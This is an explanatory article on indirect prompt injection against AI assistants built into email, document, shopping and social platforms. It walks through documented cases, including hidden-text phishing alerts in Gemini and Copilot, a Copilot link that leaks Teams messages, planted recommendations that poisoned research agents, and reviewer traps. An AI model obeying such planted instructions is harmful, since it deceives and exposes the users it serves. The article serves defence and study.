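# Indirect prompt injection through AI assistants built into content platforms

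## Assistants built into platforms and how they read a document

Indirect prompt injection manipulates an AI assistant through the material it reads. Someone puts an instruction in an email, web page, report or product review, and an assistant that later processes the material for another person follows the instruction, although the writer has no authority over the assistant. Researchers first described the problem in early 2023. Since then, email services, document editors, shops and social networks have added their own assistants, which summarise and judge what other people have written. Readers can easily mistake the result for the platform's own analysis.

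Each case involves an author, a platform, an assistant and a reader. The author writes or uploads the content. An interested author is one who gains if the assistant describes the content in a certain way. The platform holds the content and supplies the assistant. A built-in assistant is one that a platform supplies inside its own product to summarise, answer questions about or judge the content held there. It is software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. The reader wants to understand or assess the content, and may act on the assistant's answer.

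Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, make similar assumptions about assistants that make recommendations. An outside provider controls only the text about its own product, the assistant is otherwise benign, and the user makes the final decision. Their principle is that permission to publish text about a product does not give a provider authority to direct the customer's assistant, and this applies to summaries too.

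### In email, documents, shops and social networks

Gmail is the clearest example. Its AI Overview is a short summary above a long email thread, and on 10 November 2026 Google began extending it to every adult user of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools (Google, 2026). Android Authority reported the feature's expansion from paying customers to free personal accounts, first in the United States and then worldwide. The overview appears when the thread opens, without the reader asking for it. Users can switch it off. According to Google's help page *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, the setting that controls it is off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Anyone who has the reader's email address can write text that the overview summarizes.

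With documents, the assistant usually responds to a request from the reader. Google's assistant Gemini works inside Docs and Drive, its document editor and file store, and Hale (2026), in *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs, Drive*, reported in September that people could speak to it there. A user can ask Gemini to summarise a document, and a "Sources" button lists the files behind the answer, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)*. A reader who opens a listed file sees the page as it is displayed on screen, which can differ from what the model received.

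Alexa for Shopping, called Rufus until 13 May 2026, is the assistant in Amazon's shop. It launched with AI overviews on product pages and side-by-side comparisons of features, prices and reviews. By Amazon's own count, it had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Amazon says the assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and the wider web. Much of what it reads is therefore written by people who sell the products or comment on them.

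Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, answers questions and performs other tasks. A user can mention Grok under someone else's post to ask whether the post is true, and the answer appears in the thread. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers prompts aimed at 69,157 posts. Most of the prompts were requests for information or verification.

These answers carry some weight because they arrive quickly. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports 30,390 Grok answers on 29,294 posts, with a median delay of 59 seconds. X also runs Community Notes, short corrections that volunteer contributors attach to posts. Of the same posts, 968 displayed a note, about one for every thirty Grok answers, and 55 displayed it before someone first asked Grok. The sample includes only posts that someone asked Grok about, so the ratio does not describe X as a whole.

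### From document to answer

The products differ in appearance, but a summary takes much the same route in all of them.

1. The reader asks. This may be a typed question, a click on a button, or just the opening of an email thread, which the platform treats as a request.
2. Software extracts the text. A program goes through the file, page or message and collects the words, mostly without the layout.
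3. The platform joins three things into one context: its own standing instructions (to be brief and neutral, for instance), the reader's request, and the extracted text. The context is everything the model receives for one answer.
4. The model writes the answer, fragment by fragment, from that context. It has no second view of the document against which to check.
5. The interface shows the answer under the name of the platform's assistant, often right beside or above the original.

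The fifth step hides the other four. A reader sees the document and a paragraph about it, but not the context from which the assistant produced that paragraph. Google tells users on a help page that Gemini's suggestions "don't represent Google's views, and should not be attributed to Google", but the summary itself appears in the inbox, in a box that Google designed.

The text an assistant extracts from a document can differ from what a person sees on the page, though people tend to assume they are the same. A document file contains both text and instructions for drawing the page. The display program follows those instructions, while the extraction program mostly collects the text, so it can pick up words that never appear on screen and miss things that do. Some of these differences are innocent. For example, many authors write descriptions of their photographs for blind readers, and extraction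 software may collect these descriptions even though sighted readers don't see them. A chart that is obvious to a person, on the other hand, may reach the model as a few disconnected numbers or not at all.

Hidden text is text that software extracts from a document but a person looking at it does not see. An author can use it to address the assistant without the reader noticing. A visible sentence in the last pages of a long report may also go unnoticed, since few people read that far.

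### One stream of text

The third step causes the deeper difficulty. When a manager hands a clerk a letter and asks for a summary, the clerk knows which words came from the manager and which from the letter. A language model's input has no such separation. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and even the model's own reasoning arrive as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

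Developers label the parts of the input with role tags, short markers that show where each part begins and what priority it has. The platform's instructions take priority over the user's, and a retrieved page should inform the answer but not be treated as instructions. But the tags are also tokens in the same stream as everything else, and the model's tendency to follow them comes from training.

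The model may fail by mistaking retrieved text for text of a higher rank, or by ranking it correctly and then ignoring the ranking. An observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which failure occurred. Even a good answer does not prove that the model sorted its input properly, since it may have succeeded for some other reason.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the entry as a command. A language model can't enforce such a separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens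 so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

This argument is about what can be guaranteed, and it does not imply that a model follows every stray instruction in the content. Training and clearer labelling of the content can make a model much less likely to follow such instructions.

A platform probably cannot simply train its model to skip anything in a document that looks like an instruction, because ordinary documents are full of instructions. Google says Gmail's overview on phones picks out any task and deadline in an email. To do this, the model has to read a request to return a form by Friday as a fact about the email, namely that somebody wants the form back. A request aimed at the assistant may have the same grammar and appear in the same paragraph, so the model has to work out whom each sentence addresses from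 the words and tags alone.

### Origins, 2022 and 2023

The term "prompt injection" is older than most of these products. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a text and instead followed a command inside it. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term, by analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) attributed the problem to applications being built by appending the user's input to a fixed prompt.

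Willison hoped at first that prompt injection could be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection in databases, with one input for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such inputs, but it remained vulnerable through the data input. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

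In those first examples, the person who typed the hostile text was also the person using the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described attacks in which these are different people, and named them indirect prompt injection. They argued that once an application fetches web pages, files or emails and feeds them to a model, anyone who can write to those sources can reach the model, and the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual. An attacker can leave the text on a page for an assistant to retrieve, or email it to someone.

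Their best-known test used Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant at the time. Bing Chat could open in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and, with the user's permission, read the page beside it. The researchers prepared pages on their own machine with text that the browser did not display. Bing Chat read this text along with the rest of the page and acted on it. In one session it steered a conversation about the weather towards the user's work and name, then used the name to press the user to follow a link.

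In other demonstrations, the researchers interfered with the assistant's main job by getting Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results and to tilt its answers towards a political outlook. On 1 March 2023, Willison (2023) drew attention to the work in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

Even the researchers could not see exactly what the model received. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began, and that Microsoft had not made clear how it chose that content. Users of built-in assistants often cannot see what the model receives either.

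The paper presents transcripts and screenshots of successful attacks but gives no success rate. Some of the tests ran on mock applications that the researchers had built themselves, and the models are several generations old. The paper does prove that indirect prompt injection could happen in a product on general release. Its account of summaries also still holds. Greshake and colleagues described the model as a layer between people and information that others could manipulate, for example to produce wrong summaries of documents or emails. They expected the risk to be greater where the reader would find checking hard, as with a text in a foreign language or a very long document.

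### An invented example: a charity's annual report

For example, a charity that delivers meals to older people might share its 40-page annual report through an online document editor. A donor opens it and asks the built-in assistant to summarise the report and judge whether the finances are sound. Somebody who worked on the file has added an injected instruction in hidden text, meant to make any assistant call the finances strong and leave out the charity's shortfall. In this example, the model complies.

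| Part of the material | What the donor sees | What the model receives | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The donor's own question | The question, after the platform's standing instructions | A short answer in a neutral tone |
| The charity's work | Text, with photographs of volunteers | The text | An accurate sentence about the meals |
| The accounts | Income of £2.0 million, spending of £2.3 million | The same figures | The spending figure, and the fact that over half went on meals |
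| The reserves | A warning from the trustees on page 31 that reserves cover five weeks | The same warning | Nothing |
| The hidden text | Nothing | The injected instruction | A verdict that the finances are strong |

Each figure in this summary is correct, but the verdict is wrong and the summary omits the warning, which the model received in full. The donor would have to read as far as page 31 to discover this, and people usually ask for a summary to avoid that much reading. Opening the source file would not reveal the instruction either, because the file displays nothing at that spot. The trustees may not know about the instruction, since a fundraiser or an outside designer with access to the file could have added it.

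The donor might also have received much the same summary from an honest file. Models leave things out by mistake, and forty pages of cheerful prose can make a summary more favourable without any injected instruction. The donor sees only the summary, so they cannot tell whether an injected instruction, a mistake or the file's tone shaped it.

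## What counts as an injected instruction

Since a summary alone does not reveal what shaped it, a definition has to describe how a piece of text influences the assistant. A piece of text is an injected instruction if it meets three conditions:

- It reaches the assistant as content, and not from the user or the platform.
- It works by directing the model, and not by informing it.
- Its author has no authority over the task.

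Text informs a model if it adds to what the model can report, whether or not it is true, and directs the model if its author addresses a request to any assistant that may read it. Text can also direct a model by accident, when an assistant carries out a request that the author meant for a person.

An instruction that the assistant ignores still counts as an injected instruction. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes the injected instruction from the outcome the attacker wants, and uses the user's original request as the standard for a correct answer. The donor asked whether the charity's finances were sound, and nothing written in the report can change that into a request for praise.

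### Testing the three conditions

The definition excludes instructions that come from the platform itself. If a shop tells its assistant to favour the shop's own brand, customers may have good reason to object, but no outsider has interfered with the assistant, and better handling of documents would not help.

Text counts as an injected instruction only if it directs the model. Otherwise, every boast or mistake in a document would become an attack as soon as a summary repeated it. Authors should influence summaries of their own work, since a summary should convey what they wrote.

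The condition about authority is necessary because assistants often have to follow instructions in documents. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. A user who wants a summary expects the assistant to mention that sentence, but if the user asks the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a way of marking text as data and reports that in every attack that still worked, someone had explicitly told the model to use the data as instructions.

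AI developers use similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which helps resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions its model Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, but they are not principals. The fundraiser in the charity example is a third party in this sense, so the assistant should summarize the charity fairly without letting the fundraiser dictate its verdict.

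The text alone usually doesn't show who has authority. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails, with each pair differing in only one clause. One version claimed some prior permission or policy, and the other made an ordinary request. Two injection detectors given only the emails scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

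The researchers also tested the same emails with different user requests. The model LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly replied to over 97% of the emails when the user had authorised replies. When the user had authorised only reading, it still replied to about half of them, with or without a claim of permission. Whether a reply was right depended entirely on the user's request.

### Jailbreaks and false statements

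In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break the rules of its developer or platform. The user also typed the hostile text in the earliest prompt injections. OpenAI traces requests for disallowed content and injected instructions to the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. The same training may therefore help against both. But unlike a person attempting a jailbreak, who knows what they typed, the donor doesn't know that anyone else has addressed the assistant.

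A false statement in a document can do as much damage as an injected instruction. If the trustees falsely write that the charity's reserves cover eighteen months, an assistant that repeats the figure gives the donor a wrong answer but reports the document correctly. An injected instruction need not contain anything false. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the providers' injected text left the facts about the products unchanged. The resulting recommendation could rest on real properties of the product, so checking each sentence for truth would not have exposed the influence.

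One way to tell a claim from an instruction is to imagine the assistant openly attributing it to its source. A summary might reasonably include "The charity states that its reserves cover eighteen months", and the donor can decide how much to believe it. If the summary disclosed that the report contains a request for AI assistants to praise the finances, the attempt to influence the donor would fail, because no donor would treat that as evidence of sound finances.

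Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Instruction Override* that a source can steer a decision by asserting a false fact or rule as well as by giving a command, so they reject the distinction between directing and informing. They define an attack as content that attempts to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is an attack even if it is phrased as a plain statement, because the user specified the order record as the source for the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false claim of damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

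By the same reasoning, a false figure for the charity's reserves is misinformation if the donor asks what the report contains. It becomes an attack, on this definition, if the donor asks for a judgement based on the regulator's records and the assistant uses the report's figure instead.

This argument is strong for assistants that pay refunds or change records, but it applies less well to summaries. In all 90 of the researchers' cases, the user specifies what settles the decision, which few people do when they click a "summarise" button. The boundary was hard to apply even when the user did specify this. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed on whether the source lacked authority in 84.7% of them, compared with 92.8% for whether the attacker controlled the content and 98.2% for whether accepting it would cause the harm. The narrower definition suits summaries better, but a platform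 that guards only against commands leaves readers exposed to planted claims.

### Promotional text and the Cornell study

The hardest text to distinguish from prompt injection is promotional text that marketers write for AI systems to find. They call this generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation, and it is meant to make AI systems more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite certain content.

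In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech studied three open deep-research agents, which are programs that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the same few pages often came up for different questions.

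The researchers then added a short promotional text to one of these pages. In one test, the agents received only the snippets that accompany search results, and as few as 13 added words were enough to influence the report. When the search returned the altered snippet, the report mentioned the promoted product or business in 38% to 51% of runs. In another test, the agents read a whole Reddit thread, and the added text made up at most 4% of it. When the search returned the altered thread, the report mentioned the product or business in 30% to 53% of runs.

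Some of the promoted things did not exist. One added sentence recommended an invented Mexican restaurant to people near Austin, and the agent's report described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the Reddit page. In a separate test on 460 questions about dietary supplements, 10% of reports recommended a fake compound.

The researchers did all this in a simulation that altered search results before they reached the agent, because they did not want to pollute the live web. They could not fully test the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google. The study therefore shows how the three open agents respond once planted text reaches them, but gives less evidence about how long such text would survive on a moderated forum.

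Such a text doesn't have to contain an instruction to the assistant. The restaurant sentence reads like advice from one diner to another, and a real customer could have written it. Zhang said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's, and that a moderator can't forbid people to recommend restaurants. The study's percentages therefore measure how often a report repeated a claim, not how often the assistant complied with an instruction.

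Under the three conditions, the sentence about the nonexistent restaurant is a false statement, not an injected instruction. The agent weighed it badly. "One Reddit user recommends it" would have been a fair account of the evidence, but "highly recommended" was not. The broader definition does not clearly include the case either, since someone who asks for good restaurants has not ruled out the opinions of strangers. The classification matters to platforms because a filter for commands would do little here, while better weighing of sources might help a lot.

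### Poisoned training data and the assistant's own errors

Someone can also plant text in a model's training data. This changes the model itself, so it can affect answers about documents the attacker never touched. An injected instruction instead works by being in the model's context when it writes a particular answer. To tell the two apart, an investigator can remove the suspicious passage and request the summary several more times, because answers vary. If the slant disappears, it probably came from the passage.

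Assistants with long-term memory complicate this test. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot in which a rule planted in a document enters the assistant's memory. The assistant can then treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session, when the original document is no longer there to remove.

The removal test also doesn't distinguish injected instructions from ordinary misreadings. Google's AI Overviews in web search once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The advice presumably would not have appeared without the joke, but the person who posted it was not instructing an assistant or trying to mislead one. The assistant made the error by treating the joke as advice.

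### Hard cases

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint from the MIT Media Lab about essay writing with AI, contains a line on its third page that tells language models to read only a summary table. This is an injected instruction, even though the line is visible and the table is not misleading, because the person using the assistant decides how much of the paper it should consider. Someone who asks about the study's weaknesses needs more than the table. One weakness is that the final part of the experiment had only 18 participants. The paper could instead have stated where the main results are, which would inform both people and models.

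**An instruction quoted in an article.** A journalist who writes about prompt injection may quote an example without wanting any assistant to obey it, and a good summary would describe the quotation. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models by default to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Under that rule, the quotation directs the model only if the assistant acts on it anyway. This can happen because, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found, models judge the source of text more by how it sounds than by its label.

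The online forum LessWrong has a tag for posts that discuss prompt injection or contain examples of it. LessWrong's *Prompt Injection* suggests that AI agents may wish to block everything with the tag. This cautious policy would also hide articles about how to prevent prompt injection.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked identical on the page but contained a sixth problem in hidden text. Both assistants solved the hidden problem correctly, and neither added a sixth answer when given the ordinary version.

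The hidden text also asked for the assistant's identity and a cryptographic signature, among other things. Neither assistant visibly complied. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions, and then solved the extra problem. Howard ran each version once with each assistant, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

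The case is difficult because the user wanted answers to all the quiz's questions, and so let the quiz determine part of the assistant's task. Howard argues that this permission did not extend to every piece of text that software could extract. That seems right, since the user had in mind the quiz they could see, so the sixth problem narrowly qualifies as an injected instruction. But a teacher who had lost a question through a formatting mistake would have been glad to get the extra answer. Pointing out the discrepancy and letting the user decide would have worked in both situations.

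**A notice forbidding AI reuse.** A site owner may post a notice that AI systems must not copy or summarise the site. The assistant can treat the notice as information about the owner's terms. The platform may be required to respect those terms, but that requirement comes from the law or the platform's own policy. An order in the notice for the assistant to stop helping its user is an injected instruction, even if the owner has a legitimate grievance.

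A request that asks an assistant to do less can still be an injected instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a limited exception for text in a user's message that claims to come from the business running the service. Claude can be less wary of such text when it asks for more caution, because Claude would accept the same request from the user. This reasoning does not carry over well to summaries, because a request to leave out the charity's reserves also asks the assistant to do less, yet the donor would never have made it.

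**Traps for people who use AI.** The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The instructions told a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, set a similar trap in a midterm question. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports that it caught 32 students, and The Daily Dot's *'Madagascar Has Nothing to Do With the Industrial Revolution'* (2026) gives the total as 35 students.

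The organisers had authority over the reviewers, and the professor over the students, but neither had authority over the assistants, whose users were the reviewers and the students. These traps therefore meet all three conditions, even if one thinks them justified. They can also affect people who have broken no rule. ICML marked every paper, although it allowed some reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews.

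### Concealment and intent

Many people would call the ICML text an injection because it was hidden, but would hesitate over the visible MIT note. Requiring concealment has some advantages. An investigator can check for it by comparing the extracted text with the page, without guessing at anyone's motives. Visible text also gives a careful reader a chance to notice what is going on.

But whether text is hidden depends on how someone views it. Chang and colleagues define visibility relative to a particular view of the document, including any assistive technology, and treat it as one of nine ways in which injections differ. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reported that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, sometimes converts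 papers to Word documents, which made some of the hidden instructions visible. The instructions had not changed, so it would be odd to say they stopped being injections when he opened them in a different program. Visibility also does little to protect a donor who never reaches page 31.

Auer's case also shows that an expert who can read an injected instruction can still misjudge who wrote it and why. He rejected the first paper, assuming its authors had planted the text to improve their review. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading a discussion among other researchers.

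There is a reasonable case for including intent in the definition. LessWrong's definition covers text that is "meant to" make a model go against its instructions. Without intent, the definition puts a fraudster in the same category as a journalist who quotes an instruction that an assistant happens to obey. Intent also matters for blame and punishment, and a platform that bans accounts needs evidence of it.

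But the definition serves mainly to explain why an answer went wrong. A donor who receives an unearned verdict has the same problem whether the author wanted to deceive donors, meant to help AI readers or forgot to delete a note. It is better to leave concealment and intent out of the definition and record them separately, because they affect how serious the case is and who should be held responsible.

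### Hidden keywords in early search engines

Website owners were hiding text from people and showing it to machines long before language models existed. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words they contained, so some owners filled them with popular search terms that visitors could not see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that the same technique has now appeared in a US court filing.

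In both cases, an author with something to gain exploits the difference between what software extracts and what a person sees. But the hidden keywords were false evidence about a page's subject and did not instruct the search engine to do anything, so they are more like the Cornell researchers' planted recommendations than injected instructions.

A misleading search result still led to the page itself, where most visitors could see within seconds that it was not what they wanted. People often read a summary instead of the source, so they lose that chance to check. Search engines could also punish a site by lowering its rank or removing it, which hurt any business that depended on search traffic. That penalty doesn't deter the sender of a single email or the designer of one charity's report, who has no ranking to lose.

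## False alerts and replaced summaries in email

An injected instruction can add a message to an otherwise accurate email summary, or make the summary say something different from the email. The main published examples of added messages are demonstrations of phishing, in which someone poses as a trusted organisation to obtain a password, money or a click on a link.

If a replaced summary gives the wrong date for a meeting, a reader who opens the email to check will see the right date and can easily spot the contradiction. When a false alert about the reader's account appears at the end of a summary, the same check turns up no warning in the email. Some readers will become suspicious, because they know that a summary should contain only what is in the email. Others may conclude that the warning must have come from the email service, since the sender evidently didn't write it.

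### A false security alert in Gemini

On 10 July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a false alert of this sort that affected Gemini for Workspace, which includes the assistant in Gmail. A researcher had submitted it to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI.

The test email looked ordinary but contained hidden text. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini summarised the visible text and then, because of the hidden text, warned that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a telephone number to call. In a real attack, anyone who rang the number would have reached the attacker, who could then have asked for the password.

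Such an alert is plausible partly because it appears in a box that Google designed. Google manages the passwords of Gmail accounts and warns people about suspicious sign-ins, so a security warning there doesn't look out of place.

0DIN rated the social impact as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but still needed people to act on it. In July 2025, the recipient had to ask for the summary and then make the phone call. Gmail's AI Overviews now appear when a thread opens, so the recipient no longer has to ask. However, a demonstration from 2025 is weak evidence about the models behind these overviews.

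Google told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in attacks (Kovacs, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*). It also said it was constantly strengthening its defences by training its models against such attacks. Tom's Guide relayed another reply, in which Google said it was introducing some protections and would soon deploy others.

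Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports Google's statement that these measures included training its models not to respond to malicious instructions and removing suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would not have stopped this alert, which gave a telephone number, so protection depended on the model or another filter. Google's replies describe continuing work and give no date for when the demonstration stopped working. The case therefore counts as mitigated, with no confirmed fix and no known victim.

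### Three places to ask Copilot

Eight months later, a similar alert appeared in published tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, which the security company published on 12 March 2026, compares three places where a user can have Copilot summarise an email:

- **The "Summarize" button in Outlook**, Microsoft's email program, puts a summary at the top of the message. In the tests it sometimes refused to summarise a suspicious email, sometimes gave a normal summary, and sometimes displayed fragments of the injected text.
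- **The Copilot chat pane** opens beside the message in Outlook. It usually ignored the injected instruction or declined to follow it, but in some email programs it complied.
- **Copilot in Teams**, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings, was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's message at the end.

Permiso gives no number of trials for any of the three. Its tests establish that they behaved differently, but not by how much.

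In the main demonstration, the added message looked like a Microsoft security notice about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link for securing the account. In some tests, although the user had asked only for a summary of one email, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put material from them into the link. A click would then have sent private text to the attacker.

Permiso says this last result does not guarantee data theft. The user has to click a link, and the outcome also depends on what the user's account can access, how the program displays links, and which controls the employer has turned on.

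Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and traced part of the cause to the way certain programs displayed and handled links. By 17 February it had begun releasing the fix in stages. On 11 March, 47 days after the report, it confirmed that every affected product had the fix. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, a number in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

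GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory in a public vulnerability database, marks customer action as required and lists 20 apps with the fixed version of each. Nineteen are for phones and tablets, including Word, Excel and Teams, and the other is Outlook for Mac. Anyone who put off updating one of these apps could have kept using a vulnerable version after Microsoft finished releasing the fixes.

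Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited and judged exploitation less likely, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 16 March, according to a separate GCVE entry (2026).

### One product name, several levels of protection

Permiso's most useful finding for ordinary readers may be that the three places have different levels of security. Its researchers observe that "Copilot is Copilot" to users, who don't think about these differences.

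A user could reasonably expect the same result from each product, since the assistant's name, the request and the email are all the same. Any difference must come from how each product extracts the text, what instructions the platform adds, which checks it runs and how it displays the result. None of this is visible on the screen. Permiso's researchers discovered the differences by sending test emails to themselves and comparing the answers.

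Experience could mislead even a careful user. Suppose someone in an accounts department clicks "Summarize" in Outlook and Copilot refuses because the email looks suspicious. The user would naturally conclude that Copilot detects such emails. If Copilot later summarizes an email in Teams without refusing, the user has some reason to think the email passed the same test, though it may not have.

A refusal can also lead people to use the assistant somewhere less protected. Someone who needs to know what a long email says and gets no answer from the button may ask again in Teams. Permiso expects users to move to whichever place gives them an answer. It did not observe this, but most people try another button when one fails.

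A user could in principle learn which interface is safest, but that knowledge would soon be out of date. The chat pane's behaviour varied with the email program, and Microsoft's fix changed the behaviour of all three within weeks. Only the company that runs the assistant can keep track of this, so it is unreasonable to expect users to choose a safe interface.

Permiso also claims that people are more likely to believe a warning when it appears in the assistant's voice instead of the email's, an effect it calls trust transfer. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher whom Microsoft credited with the discovery, called this the most interesting result of the work. But Permiso tested Copilot and not readers, so the claim is an expert's impression that only experiments on how people respond can settle.

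### A comparison with ChatGPT

The same company, Permiso, then tested a general assistant in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. The researchers opened web pages in the Firefox browser and had ChatGPT summarise them. One was a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then immediately gave a false notice, with a working link, that someone had added a new device to the reader's account.

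The researchers got the same result with a page of their own about Kosovo, so the result was not peculiar to GitHub. In other versions, the answer contained a QR code for the reader to scan with a phone. The phone opens the address, so protections on the computer never examine it.

ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server when it displayed the answer, which revealed the reader's IP address and the time without any click. This is a small leak by itself, but an attacker could use it to confirm that someone had read the page through ChatGPT. Permiso stresses that Firefox was not at fault, since the browser only passed the page to the assistant.

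ChatGPT is not a built-in assistant in this case, because OpenAI neither runs GitHub nor holds its pages. The false notice still looked plausible because the reader also has an OpenAI account and would probably assume the notice was about that account. An added alert can therefore use the name of the company that supplies the assistant, without involving the platform that holds the content.

An attacker who uses email can choose the recipient, which suits an attack on a particular person or company, but the email has to get past spam filters and other checks that companies have built up over decades. Permiso points out that a web page faces fewer of these checks. The attacker then has to wait for someone to visit the page and ask for a summary, though a popular page could reach many strangers.

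OpenAI handled the report differently from Microsoft. Permiso submitted it on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. On 1 May Permiso sent a fuller version, which dropped the original title's claim of cross-site scripting, a more serious type of web flaw. The report was first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one.

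"Duplicate" suggests that someone had already reported the same issue to OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed that the issue was serious or had begun to fix it. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published its findings three weeks later, with no fix recorded in its timeline. Permiso describes only its own tests, with no known victim, and gives only its own side of the exchange with OpenAI.

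### When the summary replaces the document

Replaced summaries are older than any of these alerts. In June 2023, soon after Google added AI features to Google Docs, the security blog Embrace The Red tested one of them on a document containing an injected instruction. Instead of a summary, it showed the reader a false report of malware and a telephone number to call for help. In *Google Docs AI Features*, the blog judged that the effect on Google Docs was probably limited at the time, but expected more serious effects as companies gave such features more to do.

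The blog reported the result to Google on 22 June 2023, and Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The blog doesn't mention any victims.

Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, found similar effects in three Google products. In Gmail, they asked Gemini about an email and received an instruction to change their password at a lookalike address instead of information about the email. In Slides, Google's presentation program, they opened Gemini's side panel and immediately got a poem that spelled out the title of a 1980s song instead of a summary.

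The Drive test is the most troubling for anyone who checks sources. The researchers asked for a summary of one document, and an instruction in a different document determined the answer. A file shared by another person could have the same effect. A reader who opened the requested document would have found nothing unusual, even by inspecting every character in the file.

Google gave the Gmail report the same "Won't Fix" label as in 2023 and described the Slides result as already known and intended. Martin and Yeung report demonstrations but no victims.

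A reader who gets a poem instead of a summary can tell that something has gone wrong, but a replacement that keeps the email's subject and changes its facts gives no such warning. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, by Gibney of the security company Forcepoint, measured a replacement of this second kind.

### The Forcepoint test

Gibney built a summariser for the test. An Outlook add-in sent each email to a short program, which combined the headers (such as the sender and date) and text into one prompt and passed it to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The add-in then displayed the model's answer. The model's standing instructions were only to summarise the email, and the program had none of the usual protections. Gibney was therefore not testing a commercial product, and says that Outlook and the model were not the targets.

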